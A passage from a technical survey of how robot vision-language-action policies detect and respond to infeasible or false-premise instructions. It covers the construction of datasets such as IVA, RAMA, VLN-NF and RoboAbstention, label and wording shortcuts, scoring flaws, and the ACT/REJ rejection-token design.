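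$$a_{\text{CAG}} = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}})$$

Setting $\omega = 1$ gives the ordinary policy. Suppose that without language the arm would move 4 cm left, toward the familiar object, and that the instruction shifts this 3 cm to the right, so the arm moves only 1 cm left. With $\omega = 1.5$, the value used for $\pi_{0.5}$, the shift grows to 4.5 cm and the arm moves 0.5 cm right, toward the requested object.

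The version without language can be the same policy with an empty instruction or a separate model trained on images alone. With the separate model, $\pi_{0.5}$ touched the requested object in 46.3% of LIBERO-CF rollouts, up from 30.8%, and completed the requested task in 21.7%, up from 13.2%. It carried out the scene's old task in 36.2% of rollouts, down from 60.9%. On a real Franka arm, success rose by 17.2 points on average.

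All the instructions in these tests were feasible, so the gains show only that the policies follow feasible instructions better. The formula also gives little reason to expect the method to help with impossible ones. If an impossible instruction doesn't change the predicted movement, the chunks predicted with and without it are equal, and the result is the movement without language, which is usually the old task. If the instruction does change the prediction, the method amplifies that change. The robot would hold still only if the terms happened to cancel.

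ICBench addresses the question more directly because its instructions are impossible. The repair by Zhang and colleagues, Instruction-Guided Attention Recalibration, looks for attention sinks, which are tokens that absorb a lot of a network's attention regardless of their relevance. It moves 40% of the attention from sinks within the instruction to the instruction's other words. Although they describe the problem as vision crowding out language, the published formula takes no attention from the image tokens.

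The method's effect depends heavily on the policy. For impossible spatial relations on LIBERO-Goal, completion of the original task fell from 76.4% to 36.4% with $\pi_0$ and from 90.2% to 58.4% with OpenVLA-OFT, but rose slightly with $\pi_{0.5}$, from 93.6% to 96.2%. The large improvement for $\pi_0$ comes from a different variant of the method, which Zhang and colleagues adapted to how $\pi_0$ generates movements.

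Zhang and colleagues score the repair by subtracting success under an impossible instruction from success under a valid one, and read a larger difference as better use of language. A policy that reaches for a bowl and misses earns the same score as one that declines to move, an ambiguity ConflictVLA-Bench was designed to remove. This matters in their own robot trial, in which they asked a Franka arm running $\pi_0$ to put a blue cube in an open drawer, then changed the instruction so that it no longer fitted the scene. The unmodified policy often put the cube in the drawer anyway. With the repair, the arm produced "hovering or empty grasp attempts", which they regard as safe behaviour and as a sign that the policy had detected the inconsistency.

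An empty grasp attempt is close to a typical case of Failed Persistence. Hovering is harder to classify because the policy may have withheld action or stalled between two movements. Zhang and colleagues don't report how the arm's path compares with that of a valid rollout, or in how many rollouts the arm never left its starting position. Either measurement would help distinguish the two explanations.

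## How false-premise instructions are made for training and testing

Ordinary demonstrations contain no instructions that contradict the scene, so researchers have to write their own. They usually take a recorded demonstration and change its instruction, leaving the images and joint positions as they were. They then train the model to output a refusal or correction instead of the recorded movement.

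### Three training pairs from one demonstration

Hsieh and colleagues start from RLBench demonstrations of nine tasks, with 800 episodes per task. At each step, their model receives an image from the front camera and a prompt that states the type of robot, the task and the arm's last five joint positions. For a valid instruction, the target output is text containing a visual trace and the next action. The visual trace lists the points in the image that the gripper will pass through by the end of the episode. The action consists of seven joint velocities and a value that opens or closes the gripper.

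To create a false premise, a language model replaces the target object in the instruction with a noun from the in-domain or the out-of-domain pool. An in-domain replacement must be absent from the scene of the episode in question. GPT generated the list of out-of-domain nouns. For one step of a demonstration of closing a jar, the recipe gives these pairs:

| Pair | Task in the prompt | Target output |
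|---|---|---|
| Valid | Close the jar | The visual trace and the next action |
| In-domain false premise | Close the blue safe | "I don't see a safe in the current scene. Do you mean jar?" Once the user says yes and asks for the jar: the visual trace and the next action |
| Out-of-domain false premise | Close the elephant | "I couldn't find an elephant in the current scene." |

All three pairs use the same image and joint positions. The in-domain pair still uses the demonstrated movement, because the model has to produce it after the user confirms, but the out-of-domain pair does not use it.

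The object the model suggests is the noun that the rewriter removed, so nobody has to write corrections by hand. But this makes the jar the right suggestion in every jar-closing scene, so a model could learn to name whatever object goes with the scene and ignore what the user asked for. In the published example, the user accepts the suggestion, but a real person who wants the safe may have no use for the jar.

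### How much of the training data is false

Hsieh and colleagues report that about 65% of episodes contain in-domain false premises and about 20% contain out-of-domain ones, "introduced at 10% of steps within each episode". If the 10% applies to both types and episodes are about equally long, the share of training steps with a false instruction is

$$(0.65 + 0.20) \times 0.10 = 0.085$$

or 8.5%, made up of 6.5% in-domain and 2% out-of-domain.

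The paper's other descriptions could imply different shares of false instructions. One sentence could mean that the 10% applies only to in-domain episodes. If every step of an out-of-domain episode had a false instruction, the share would be $0.65 \times 0.10 + 0.20$, or 26.5%. The appendix describes rewriting 85% of the original valid prompts. If each step counts as a prompt, 85% of steps would have false instructions, ten times the lowest estimate.

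The lowest estimate is the most plausible. The *IVA* project page (Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) applies the 10% figure to false premises in general and describes the remaining episodes as valid. The appendix is also consistent with this estimate if "prompt" there means the instruction for a whole episode, and the researchers rewrite that instruction once and insert the new version at a tenth of the steps.

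The difference between 8.5% and 85% matters to anyone reproducing the recipe. At 8.5%, an episode with false premises has nine valid steps for every false one, all in the same scene, so the scene alone doesn't determine whether the model should move or object. Motor training also loses little. If every in-domain example includes the confirmation and the movement, only the 2% of steps with out-of-domain instructions have no movement to imitate. At 85%, the model would rarely receive a valid instruction on the first try.

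### Swapping words by program

The RAMA benchmark applies the same idea to CALVIN but changes more than nouns. Song and colleagues first use GPT-4o to mark the words in each instruction that give the action, object, colour, shape and direction. A program then replaces one of these parts with a random entry from a library, so that "go push the blue block" becomes "go push the orange block".

The part of speech of the replaced word determines the type of defect. A new adjective produces a visual or physical defect, such as an orange block or a triangular one. A new noun produces a semantic defect ("Push the red computers to the right"), and a new verb produces a motion defect ("Step on the red block"). Song and colleagues then add synonymous wordings and 7,313 training instructions that combine several replacements. They use a program to replace words for these four types because GPT-4o did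 not reliably leave the rest of the sentence unchanged.

The unsafe and out-of-context instructions don't need that control, so GPT-4o writes them itself. Its prompt contains a list of what is on the CALVIN desk and a request for at least five instructions of the required kind. The results include "Insert the red block into the LED socket" and "Harvest the moonlight to water the invisible plants".

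The target output is a chat reply. For a valid instruction, the assistant agrees to help and produces a special token that starts the motor policy. For a defective one, it apologizes and produces a rejection token. The training mixture is 70% ordinary CALVIN data and 30% RAMA data.

RAMA has 14,412 defective instructions, 14,253 for training and 159 for testing. The paper's introduction gives the test set size as 1,000, but the counts in its table add up to 159. The test set has only 18 to 40 instructions for each type of defect, so one instruction can change the score for a type by 2.5 to 5.6 percentage points.

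During training, a program replaces the instruction of a CALVIN demonstration with a randomly chosen defective one. It doesn't need to check the image, because all CALVIN scenes contain the same objects, and the only blocks are red, blue and pink. An instruction that mentions an orange block, for example, is always correctly labeled as defective.

### Establishing that something is absent

Scans and photographs of real rooms have no fixed inventory, so researchers need other evidence that an object is missing. *VLN-NF* begins with instructions from REVERIE, a dataset in which a robot must find an object in a scanned building. Each instruction comes with a target object and a list of the objects in the target's room. GPT-3.5 replaces the target with a plausible object that isn't on the list and changes the verb to suit. In one case, "turn off the exhaust fan" in a laundry room becomes "sit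 on the stool".

An object detector called GLIP then searches every panorama of the room for the stool. If it finds one in any view with a confidence of at least 0.7, the program rejects the stool and requests a different object. If it finds none, the instruction enters the dataset with NOT-FOUND as the correct final answer.

The robot should give that answer only after looking around, so the researchers also create a reference path through the room. When the instruction contains a landmark, as in "the lamp nearest the bedroom door", the path visits the viewpoints from which the original object was visible. Otherwise, each step goes to the neighbouring viewpoint that reveals the most new objects. The researchers discard episodes in which this second kind of path reveals less than 85% of the room's objects. After all filtering, they keep 45% of the REVERIE episodes. Each false instruction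 is paired with a valid one that has the same building, starting point and room.

Yeke and colleagues work from single photographs and write new instructions from scratch. For RoboAbstention, they took 250 images from each of five datasets, mostly of robots or people handling objects indoors. The process has three phases:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a vision-language model, lists the visible objects with their colour, size, state and location, choosing from fixed vocabularies where possible. It also lists objects that are absent and would be surprising in such a scene.
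2. Fixed rules derive what a robot couldn't do. An object on the absent list can become a missing referent. An object in a larger size class than a container gives a physically infeasible placement. A monitor with the state "off" can't be turned off.
3. A program fills in one of 171 templates. For two red bowls, for example, the template "pick up the [colour] [object]" gives the ambiguous instruction "pick up the red bowl".

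The researchers then keep at most one instruction per category for each image, which gives 6,069 instructions for 1,250 images. The categories are very uneven, with 1,250 missing referents but only 50 physically infeasible requests. The set contains no valid instructions, so a planner that always abstained would get a perfect score.

### Relabelling with instructions the robot can carry out

*CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also adds new instructions to old recordings, but these instructions are feasible and come with new movements. If a robot in a recording puts corn in a pot and there is also a plate on the table, a vision-language model proposes "put the corn on the plate". A second model breaks this down into a simple command, such as "move the corn to the plate", and a policy trained on simple commands generates the movement. Glossop and colleagues produced 500,000 such instructions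 and movements from 60,000 recordings in the Bridge dataset.

Their aim is to stop policies from ignoring language when the image gives the task away. They describe the problem with conditional mutual information, which measures how much the instruction $\ell$ reveals about the action $a$ when the policy already has the observation $o$:

$$I(a; \ell \mid o) = H(a \mid o) - H(a \mid \ell, o)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty about the action in bits. If every image of a jar is paired with "close the jar" and the same movement, the image alone determines the action, so both terms are zero and the instruction adds no information. If half the examples with that image are instead paired with "push the jar to the left" and a different movement, the instruction provides one bit of information about the action. Glossop and colleagues present this as a conceptual motivation and describe its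 precise connection to their method as heuristic.

In tests on a real arm with distracting objects on the table, a policy trained with the extra data succeeded about twice as often as one trained without it. The two performed similarly without distractors, as expected if the benefit came from using the instruction.

False-premise training data also make the instruction informative. If a tenth of the examples with a given image have a false-premise instruction, the choice between moving and objecting carries about 0.47 bits of information. Unlike these data, CAST never shows the policy an instruction it should not carry out. If the vision-language model proposes an instruction about an object that isn't there, CAST could even accidentally teach the policy to move in response to a false premise.

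This kind of accident is probably uncommon. Eleven people judged 440 labels from the navigation version of the dataset. They found about 70% of the new feasible instructions correct, and about 60% of the labels describing what the robot had done. Most errors concerned how the movement related to the surroundings, such as an ending that would cause a collision. The model was good at recognizing objects.

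### When the label is wrong

A false-premise label is wrong if the object named in the instruction is in the scene. Training on such an example teaches the model to refuse something it can do, and testing on it penalizes a model that behaved correctly. The likelihood of this error depends on the source of the scene description.

Although the scene file in simulation lists every object, Hou and colleagues inspected ConflictVLA-Bench, then rechecked the flagged cases and a sample from every category. They also removed conflicts that can't be verified from the observable task context, which matters when an object might be inside a closed drawer. Hsieh and colleagues reviewed 200 randomly chosen prompts for grammar and correctness, but don't report how many were faulty. Song and colleagues describe no manual check. Most RAMA labels are reliable because the inventory is fixed, but some motion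 labels are debatable. One published example is "Flick the red block", which a gripper could arguably do by knocking the block with a finger.

For photographs, the labels depend on how accurately the vision-language model records objects and their states. If it records a monitor showing a dark picture as "off", the rules will produce "turn off the monitor" as an infeasible instruction, even though the monitor is on. Yeke and colleagues acknowledge that missed objects and wrong states carry through to the labels. They had four people label 200 planner responses to check their automatic judge, but they don't report a similar check of the instructions.

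The prompt specifies missing objects that would be surprising in the scene, which reduces the risk that the vision-language model proposes an object that is actually there. The model is unlikely to overlook a rubber duck on a workbench, for example. But the test therefore contains few of the mistakes people really make, such as asking for a mug that is usually on the table but is now missing.

*VLN-NF* instead requires replacement objects to be plausible, which makes them more likely to be somewhere in the room, so it needs the detector. The confidence threshold of 0.7 is lenient for this purpose, because a stool behind a door that is detected with a confidence of 0.6 counts as absent. People checked 5% of the 3,314 pairs (about 166) against all the panoramas and found errors in fewer than 2% of those, or at most three pairs. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could be as high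 as about 5%.

### When the wording gives the answer away

Even when every label in a dataset is correct, a model may learn to predict the labels without comparing the instruction with the scene. RAMA is especially vulnerable to this because many of its defective instructions could be caught with a list of forbidden words, such as "orange", "computers" and "teddy bears", which describe nothing on the CALVIN desk. Plural nouns could be another cue, since every published example of a noun swap replaces a single block with a plural noun. "Open the red drawer" is a little harder to catch because "red" and "drawer" both appear in valid instructions, but no scene has a red drawer, so a model could still learn to reject the phrase without checking the scene.

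A model could learn to reject the in-domain false instructions of Hsieh and colleagues without looking at the image. A simple word list would not be enough, because an object such as a safe does appear in another of their nine tasks. But each task has its own type of sentence, and only the jar task involves closing anything, so the model could learn that "close the" followed by any noun other than "jar" is false. It could reject "take the drawer off the grill" in the same way.

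A good control would be to train a classifier on the instructions alone. If it detected false premises as accurately as the full model, the detection scores would not be evidence that the model had checked the scene. Neither Hsieh and colleagues nor Song and colleagues report such a test.

The pairs in *VLN-NF* are harder to solve from the text alone, because a stool that is missing from the laundry room may be a valid target elsewhere. Some cues probably remain. The researchers compared how often each object occurs in the full REVERIE data and in their final dataset, using total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The distance was 0.03 after filtering alone and 0.16 after the rewriting, which they consider modest and expected. Still, an object that GPT-3.5 often chooses but people seldom ask for would be a clue that the answer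 is NOT-FOUND.

Research on question-answering models suggests that the risk is real. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compiled 1,636 questions that a robot shouldn't answer about indoor scenes, and paired each with an answerable counterpart. People wrote the questions, and two other annotators reviewed each one. Models that the researchers fine-tuned to abstain still overfitted to cues in the text, so human authorship and careful review don't remove the problem by themselves.

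*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) identifies a similar weakness in one of its own training sets, where the refusal questions come from so few templates (36) that a model could learn the templates themselves. The paper also tests whether learning to reject false premises carries over to another kind of bad input. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 12,000 examples from an existing dataset, half of them with false premises about a valid image, then asked it valid questions about invalid images. Its error score on these questions rose from 0.447 to 0.739, which means it became worse at declining them. The result comes from a single training run, but it suggests that a model can learn to object to one kind of fault without learning to check its input in general.

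The most direct way to keep a model from relying on the text alone is to pair each instruction with two scenes, one in which its premise is true and one in which it is false. Given "Close the safe", the robot should act if there is a safe and raise an objection if there is only a jar. A model that read only the text could do no better than chance at telling the two cases apart. This method requires demonstrations of the task in the true-premise scene, so it takes more work than swapping nouns in existing recordings.

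### What is new in the test sets

A model that relies on words it saw in training should do worse when the test uses new ones, but none of the four datasets clearly provides such a test. The table shows how training and testing differ in each dataset and what share of the instructions is infeasible.

| Dataset | New scenes in the test | New objects in the false instructions | New wording in the test | Infeasible share |
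|---|---|---|---|---|
| IVA data (Hsieh and colleagues) | New object positions in the same nine tasks | None reported | None reported | Training: probably 8.5% of steps; test: half of the prompts |
| RAMA (Song and colleagues) | A CALVIN scene absent from training | None reported | 159 new defective sentences; new paraphrases of valid ones | Training: about 30%; test: one instruction in six |
| RoboAbstention (Yeke and colleagues) | No training set | No training set | No training set | Test: 100% |
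| *VLN-NF* | Ten new buildings, with 718 pairs | None reported | New sentences from the same rewriting process | Training and test: 50% |

RAMA's 159 test instructions don't occur in the training set, but Song and colleagues don't report keeping any colours, nouns or verbs out of it, so the test may reuse words from training. If training includes "push the orange block" and the test includes "slide the orange block to the right", a model that has learned to reject "orange" will pass. The reworded valid instructions in the test can reveal whether a model rejects all unfamiliar wording, but not whether it rejects particular words.

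RoboAbstention avoids the problem for now because it has no training set and the planners it tests haven't learned from its templates. But its images and templates are public, and Yeke and colleagues warn that future models could overfit to them.

### How often people give infeasible instructions

The shares in the table are design choices, and Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that their balance is artificial. There is little evidence about how often real instructions contain false premises. Wu and colleagues showed videos of indoor scenes to 50 people, collected 500 questions for a robot, and judged that 32.4% of the questions called for abstention. That share includes vague questions and matters of taste as well as false premises. *VLN-NF* cites a 2002 memory experiment in which people misremembered where an object was in about one in seven trials. Neither figure measures how often people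 give a robot arm an impossible command, and the rate is presumably lower when the user is looking at the same table as the robot.

The share of infeasible instructions affects how useful a given level of accuracy is. Suppose a robot objects to 95% of infeasible instructions and wrongly rejects 5% of valid ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, 95% of its objections are justified. If only one instruction in twenty is infeasible, as might happen in a kitchen where the user knows what is on the counter, half of its objections are mistakes.

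## Training one model to object, suggest an alternative or act

Hsieh and colleagues use their false-premise data to train a policy they call Instruct-Verify-and-Act (IVA), which answers every prompt with text. For a valid instruction, the text is numbers that move the arm. For an instruction with a false premise, it is an objection in plain English, sometimes with a suggested alternative. The same network produces both, so no separate module determines whether the robot should move.

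### The model underneath

IVA builds on *LLARVA* (2024), a VLA policy that treats robot control as text generation. It starts from LLaVA 1.5, an open vision-language model. The CLIP image encoder turns the camera image into vectors, and a small projection layer converts them into the format the language model uses for words. The language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, then processes the image and prompt together and generates its reply one token at a time.

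During robot training, the image encoder and the word embeddings stay frozen. The rest of the language model changes only through LoRA, which leaves each large weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns a small correction, so that the network computes with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices with far fewer entries than $W$. IVA keeps this arrangement, so it can detect a missing object only through visual features that CLIP already supplies. *LLARVA* used a single camera image of 128 by 128 pixels and attributed some failures with thin handles and small holes to that coarse input.

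The prompt has a fixed template. The user's instruction fills one slot, and software fills the others:

| Part | Template wording | In the grill task |
|---|---|---|
| Robot and control mode | "You are a [Robot] robot using [Control Mode] control" | A Franka arm under joint control |
| Task | "The task is [Task Description]" | "take the chicken off the grill" |
| Recent positions | "the previous [h] steps are [Proprioceptive States]" | Five lists of seven joint angles |
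| Request | A question asking for the gripper's trajectory and the next [n] actions | One action |

The reply to a valid prompt starts with the visual trace and ends with the eight numbers of the next action, so the model writes out a path before it chooses the action. The trace seems to help, since *LLARVA* succeeded in 61% of rollouts on four RLBench tasks with it and 46% without it.

### Why text output lets one model talk and move

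Let $R$ be the reply the model should give, made up of the tokens $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, with $o_t$ for the image and $l_t$ for the complete prompt. The training loss is the standard cross-entropy for language models:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{|R|} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i},\, o_t,\, l_t)$$

Here $x_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before the $i$-th one. The paper's formula omits it, but the decoder is autoregressive, so each token depends on the earlier ones. The loss is small when the model gives each correct token a high probability. It treats digits and words the same way, so a sentence such as "I couldn't find an elephant" can serve as a target too.

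RT-2 can't object during a robot task because its output is then restricted to action tokens. A policy with a separate motor component needs a way to keep that component idle while the language model objects. LLARVA's design has neither obstacle, so it could write an objection, but its robot training included no examples of one.

In the published training examples, every reply with an action begins with "2D visual trace" and every objection begins with "I", so the first token largely determines whether the model acts or objects. In principle, a builder could make the robot object more or less often by setting a threshold on the probability of "I", but Hsieh and colleagues report only the final replies, not the token probabilities.

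That one token is a tiny part of what the model learns to write. In the grill example below, the reply with the action contains 62 numbers, while the objection is 12 words long. If every token counts equally, most of the training signal comes from digits.

LLARVA trained in two stages, first on 8.5 million images with traces from 37 datasets, mostly of real robots, and then on demonstrations of the target tasks. Hsieh and colleagues replace this with one stage on a "unified dataset", which took 8 hours on eight A100 processors. They don't make clear whether IVA starts from LLARVA's pretrained weights. This could affect how well IVA carries out actions, because the first stage raised LLARVA's average success on the same four tasks from 44% to 61%.

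### Two instructions from input to output

Suppose a chicken is on the grill and the user says "take the drawer off the grill". This is an in-domain false premise, because drawers occur in another task. Software puts the sentence into the template and adds the joint positions. An episode starts with no history, so four of the five lists contain only zeros. The decoder reads the prompt with the camera image and writes, "I don't see drawer in the current scene. Do you mean chicken?" The reply contains no action, so the arm has nothing to execute.

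If the user agrees, a second prompt begins with "Yes" and repeats the whole template with "take the chicken off the grill" as the new task. The decoder then outputs a trace of 27 points, from (61, 51) to (79, 51) in image coordinates, and one action. The action's largest joint velocity is 0.0588, so the movement is very small.

The second prompt states the corrected task in full, so the model doesn't have to infer what "yes" refers to. In a real system, software or the user would have to supply that complete sentence.

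An example of an out-of-domain false premise is "take the elephant off the grill". This request uses the same template as the drawer request and differs from it by one noun, but the decoder outputs "I couldn't find an elephant in the current scene." It suggests no alternative, and the exchange ends. To reply correctly, IVA has to learn both whether to object to a noun and whether that noun calls for a suggestion.

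### The test and its scoring

Hsieh and colleagues test IVA on nine RLBench tasks, with 25 episodes per task and the objects in new positions each time. They use one random seed, whereas *LLARVA* averaged over five. Each episode has both a valid prompt and a false-premise prompt. One sentence in the paper could mean that each episode gets only one, but the success rates on valid instructions are all multiples of 4%, which fits 25 valid rollouts per task.

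A program first parses IVA's reply as an acceptance or an objection. When IVA accepts, the arm executes the predicted velocities and RLBench's success detector judges the result. For an out-of-domain false premise, IVA scores 1 if it explicitly refuses. For an in-domain false premise, it scores 1 if it redirects the user to the correct object and 0 if it attempts any impossible action. When an episode contains several such steps, its score is the average of the steps' scores.

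The in-domain "detection" score also measures correction, because IVA has to name the right object. However, the rules don't cover the case where IVA objects properly but suggests the wrong thing.

They also give an accepted instruction credit for detection only if the executed trajectory "exactly matches the ground-truth". Taken literally, this rule would deny credit when the arm closed the jar by a slightly different route. The success rates in the results table presumably come from RLBench's success detector instead.

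### Detection results

IVA scored 100% on in-domain false premises in all nine tasks. On out-of-domain ones, it scored 100% in seven tasks: taking meat off a grill, pushing buttons, putting money in a safe, dragging a cube with a stick, sliding a block, sweeping dirt into a dustpan and closing a jar. It scored 80% in the other two, opening a drawer and turning a tap. The paper doesn't show the failed replies, so it's unclear whether the arm moved or IVA wrongly offered an alternative.

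It also does not give the number of prompts of each type. An 80% score could mean four out of five or twenty out of twenty-five. If the 25 false-premise prompts per task were split the same way in every task and each was scored simply as right or wrong, an 80% score requires the number of out-of-domain prompts per task to be a multiple of five. That leaves between 45 and 180 in-domain prompts over the nine tasks. A perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2% on 180 prompts, or up to about 6% on 45.

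### The published figures disagree

The paper, its project page and its ACL Anthology entry give several summary figures that don't match the per-task results.

| Published figure | Where it appears | What the per-task results give |
|---|---|---|
| 97.78% out-of-domain detection | Results text, project page | 95.56% |
| Detection gain of 97.56% | Abstract and introduction of the PDF | 97.78 points |
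| Gain of 50.78% in successful responses to false premises | Abstract and introduction of the PDF | 50.89 points, on a score that includes valid instructions |
| Detection gain of 58.89% | Anthology abstract | 97.78 points |
| Gain of 27.89% in successful responses to false premises | Anthology abstract | 50.89 points, on the same mixed score |
| Eight tasks | Introduction | Nine tasks |

The first discrepancy arises because an average across both types is reported as the average for one. Seven scores of 100% and two of 80% average 95.56%. Averaging that with the in-domain 100% gives the reported 97.78%. The *IVA* project page repeats the error.

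The other percentages are harder to place. The overall score in the results table is the average of detection and success on valid instructions. If $D$ is IVA's gain over the baseline in detection, $V$ the gain in success on valid instructions and $G$ the gain in the overall score, then

$$G = \frac{D + V}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = 2G - D$$

The two figures in the PDF's abstract give $V = 2 \times 50.78 - 97.56 = 4.00$ points, exactly the difference in the results table. The "successful responses" figure is therefore almost certainly the gain in the overall score, mislabeled. Both figures would be correct to the second decimal if average detection on a single task had been two points lower, which suggests a small late change to the table.

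The figures in the Anthology abstract by Hsieh and colleagues give $V = 2 \times 27.89 - 58.89 = -3.11$ points. That would fit an earlier round of experiments in which IVA detected only 58.89% of false premises and did slightly worse than the baseline on valid tasks. The PDF seems to retain wording from such a round, since there is a "slight drop in performance" on valid instructions in the text but a slight rise in the table.

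This reconstruction is a guess, but the arithmetic fits well. If it is right, detection rose by 39 points between two versions of the work, and the paper doesn't explain what changed, which anyone trying to reproduce IVA would need to know. The per-task results, 100% in-domain and 95.56% out-of-domain, are the best guide to the model in the final paper.

### Why the baseline's 0% is uninformative

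The comparison model, LLARVA with ordinary training, scored 0% on both types of false premise in all nine tasks. Its training contained only valid instructions, so it had learned to answer every robot prompt with a trace and an action. Responses earned credit only if they objected to or corrected the instruction in words, so LLARVA was certain to score 0%, and IVA's gain over it equals IVA's own score.

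A more useful baseline would be a model with some chance of objecting, such as the original LLaVA, which can answer questions like "Is there a drawer in this picture?" Hsieh and colleagues don't report that comparison, or a text-only control that would show whether IVA checks the scene at all.

The safe task is another reason to doubt that IVA's "I don't see" responses depend only on what the camera shows. A valid instruction for this task tells the robot to put money on a particular shelf of the safe. *LLARVA* shows an example in which the camera sees only the back and top of the safe, not the shelves. If IVA has the same view, it can see neither a shelf nor a drawer, yet it must accept an instruction that names a shelf and reject one that names a drawer. It probably does this partly by learning which objects belong to the task.

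The LLARVA baseline in the IVA paper is also weaker than the published model. It averaged 38.67% success on these nine tasks, while *LLARVA* reports rates that average 62%. On the grill task, the baseline succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 80% in *LLARVA*. This doesn't affect detection, but it complicates any comparison on valid instructions.

### What the test leaves out

IVA was tested only in simulation. LLARVA did control a real Franka arm that picked up, stacked and unstacked cubes, so the design can work outside a simulator, but there is no evidence on whether IVA can still object to infeasible instructions under real lighting and clutter. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their instructions are short and their scenes contain few distracting objects.

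The recipe also creates every false premise by replacing the target object, so IVA never has to detect a wrong colour or place, which would be harder to detect from the noun alone.

Hsieh and colleagues score IVA's response in a single pass and report no success rate for the task that follows a "yes". Since the second prompt is nearly identical to an ordinary valid one, IVA would probably do about as well as it does on valid instructions, which varies enormously by task. On the jar task, IVA detected every false premise but completed none of its 25 valid rollouts, so it would probably fail even after a user answered "yes" to "Do you mean jar?"

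The jar question may be ambiguous as well. Scenes in *LLARVA* always contain two jars of different colours, and only one is the target. If the IVA scenes do too, a user who says yes still hasn't told the robot which jar to close.

The published examples also never show a user rejecting the suggestion. *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) describes a robot policy that holds a dialogue of several turns before it acts, but the dialogue is meant to resolve ambiguous instructions.

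IVA judges from one image whether an object is there, but a robot that has to search a room must also learn when to give up. *VLN-NF* added a NOT-FOUND action to DUET, an existing navigation model, and found that DUET could then give up too early.

### Later work

No other group appears to have re-tested IVA. Hou and colleagues cite it as an example of a policy with an explicit way to object, but don't include it among the eight policies they evaluate.

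*Leap-VLA* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest later design. Its policy has a vision-language model that updates its view of the scene about once a second, and a faster component that produces the movements. The vision-language model also learns to write a verdict on whether the instruction fits the scene, along with a short rationale that includes a description of the image. At run time, a negative verdict can keep the arm from moving.

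The training data includes instructions from other LIBERO suites paired with LIBERO-Goal scenes. Pairs were kept only if at least one object named in the instruction was missing from the simulator's object list for the scene. The correct action for these pairs is to stay still.

When Yang and colleagues first trained the verdict, the model learned to recognize the scene and ignore the instruction, because all the negative examples came from LIBERO-Goal scenes and all the positive ones from elsewhere. It blocked every rollout in LIBERO-Goal scenes, including the feasible ones, and justified this by citing objects that weren't in the instruction. Yang and colleagues fixed the problem by adding feasible instructions for the same scenes. IVA's data avoid this shortcut if, as seems likely, most steps in every scene keep their valid instruction.

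A second problem bears more directly on the idea of one model that both writes and moves. Yang and colleagues train with two losses, one for movement and one for text, and weight the second by a factor $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, learning to generate text damaged the policy's movements, because both losses adjust some of the same weights. The policy completed only 6 of 20 feasible rollouts, even with the gate switched off. With $\lambda$ lowered to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, it completed 16, 19 and all 20. The robot stayed still on mismatched instructions at every setting, so the extra weight on text brought no benefit. IVA has a single loss, so it has no $\lambda$ to adjust. The nearest equivalent is the share of false-premise examples in its training data, and Hsieh and colleagues report results for only one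 mixture.

In the final version, the verdict blocked 166 of 180 rollouts with mismatched instructions, including 81 of 90 whose pairing of scene and instruction was not in the training data. It let all 20 feasible rollouts through. In each of the 14 misses, some of the objects named in the instruction were present, and the arm stayed still anyway.

Learning to write the rationale also seems to have taught the policy to hold still when given mismatched instructions. Without rationale training, but with the same mix of feasible and mismatched instructions, 66% to 70% of video frames from mismatched rollouts showed visible motion. With rationale training, none did, even when the verdict could not block the arm.

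These results are more informative than IVA's in one respect, because the comparison isolates the effect of the written reasoning. However, the sample of feasible rollouts is small, and 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%.

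## A rejection token between the language model and the motor policy

IVA uses a single network to produce both objections and movements. In RationalVLA, by Song and colleagues, a language model checks the instruction against the camera image, and a separate motor policy moves the arm. The language model ends every reply with one of two special tokens. ACT starts the motor policy, and REJ is meant to stop it.

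### From instruction to movement

The language model is LLaVA 1.5, which IVA also builds on. The model receives an image of the scene and a question such as "Can you control the robot to lift the red block?" If the red block is there, it should write "Sure, I will lift the red block", followed by ACT. If the user asks for an orange block and there isn't one, it should write "Sorry, I can not lift the orange block", followed by REJ.

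The motor policy never reads this reply. It receives the hidden vector of the ACT token, which is the list of numbers that the language model's last layer computes at that position. By then the model has processed the image, the request and its own reply, so the vector can carry information about all three. A small learned layer $\Psi$ converts the hidden vector $h_{\text{ACT}}$ into a goal $z$, and the motor policy $\pi_\theta$ computes the action $a$ from that goal, its visual observations $o$ and the arm's own state $p$:

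$$z = \Psi(h_{\text{ACT}}), \qquad a = \pi_\theta(o, p, z)$$

The motor policy is 3D Diffuser Actor, a diffusion policy. It starts from a random gripper movement and corrects it over several passes, each time predicting the remaining error in position and rotation. The original version encodes the instruction with CLIP's text encoder. Song and colleagues replace that encoding with $z$.

After REJ, the goal is a vector of zeros, which should stop the arm, but the paper doesn't explain why it would. A goal of zeros differs from a command for zero movement, and a diffusion policy outputs a movement for any goal unless it has learned otherwise. An empty instruction is a similar case, and it didn't stop the policies that Jang and colleagues tested. Either RationalVLA's motor policy has learned to hold still when it receives zeros, or the surrounding software skips the policy after REJ. *HazardArena*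 (2026), a safety benchmark for VLA policies, avoids this uncertainty by using an explicit zero-motion command for refusals.

Shentu, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced the ACT token in *From LLMs to Actions*. They connected LLaVA to the same motor policy but had no token for refusing. The idea for REJ comes partly from image segmentation, in which a model outlines the objects a user names. In *GSVA*, Xia, Han and colleagues (2024) trained such a model to output a rejection token for objects that aren't in the picture.

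### Training the two networks together

The training loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = 1 \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}} + 100 \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{LLM}} + 1 \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}$$

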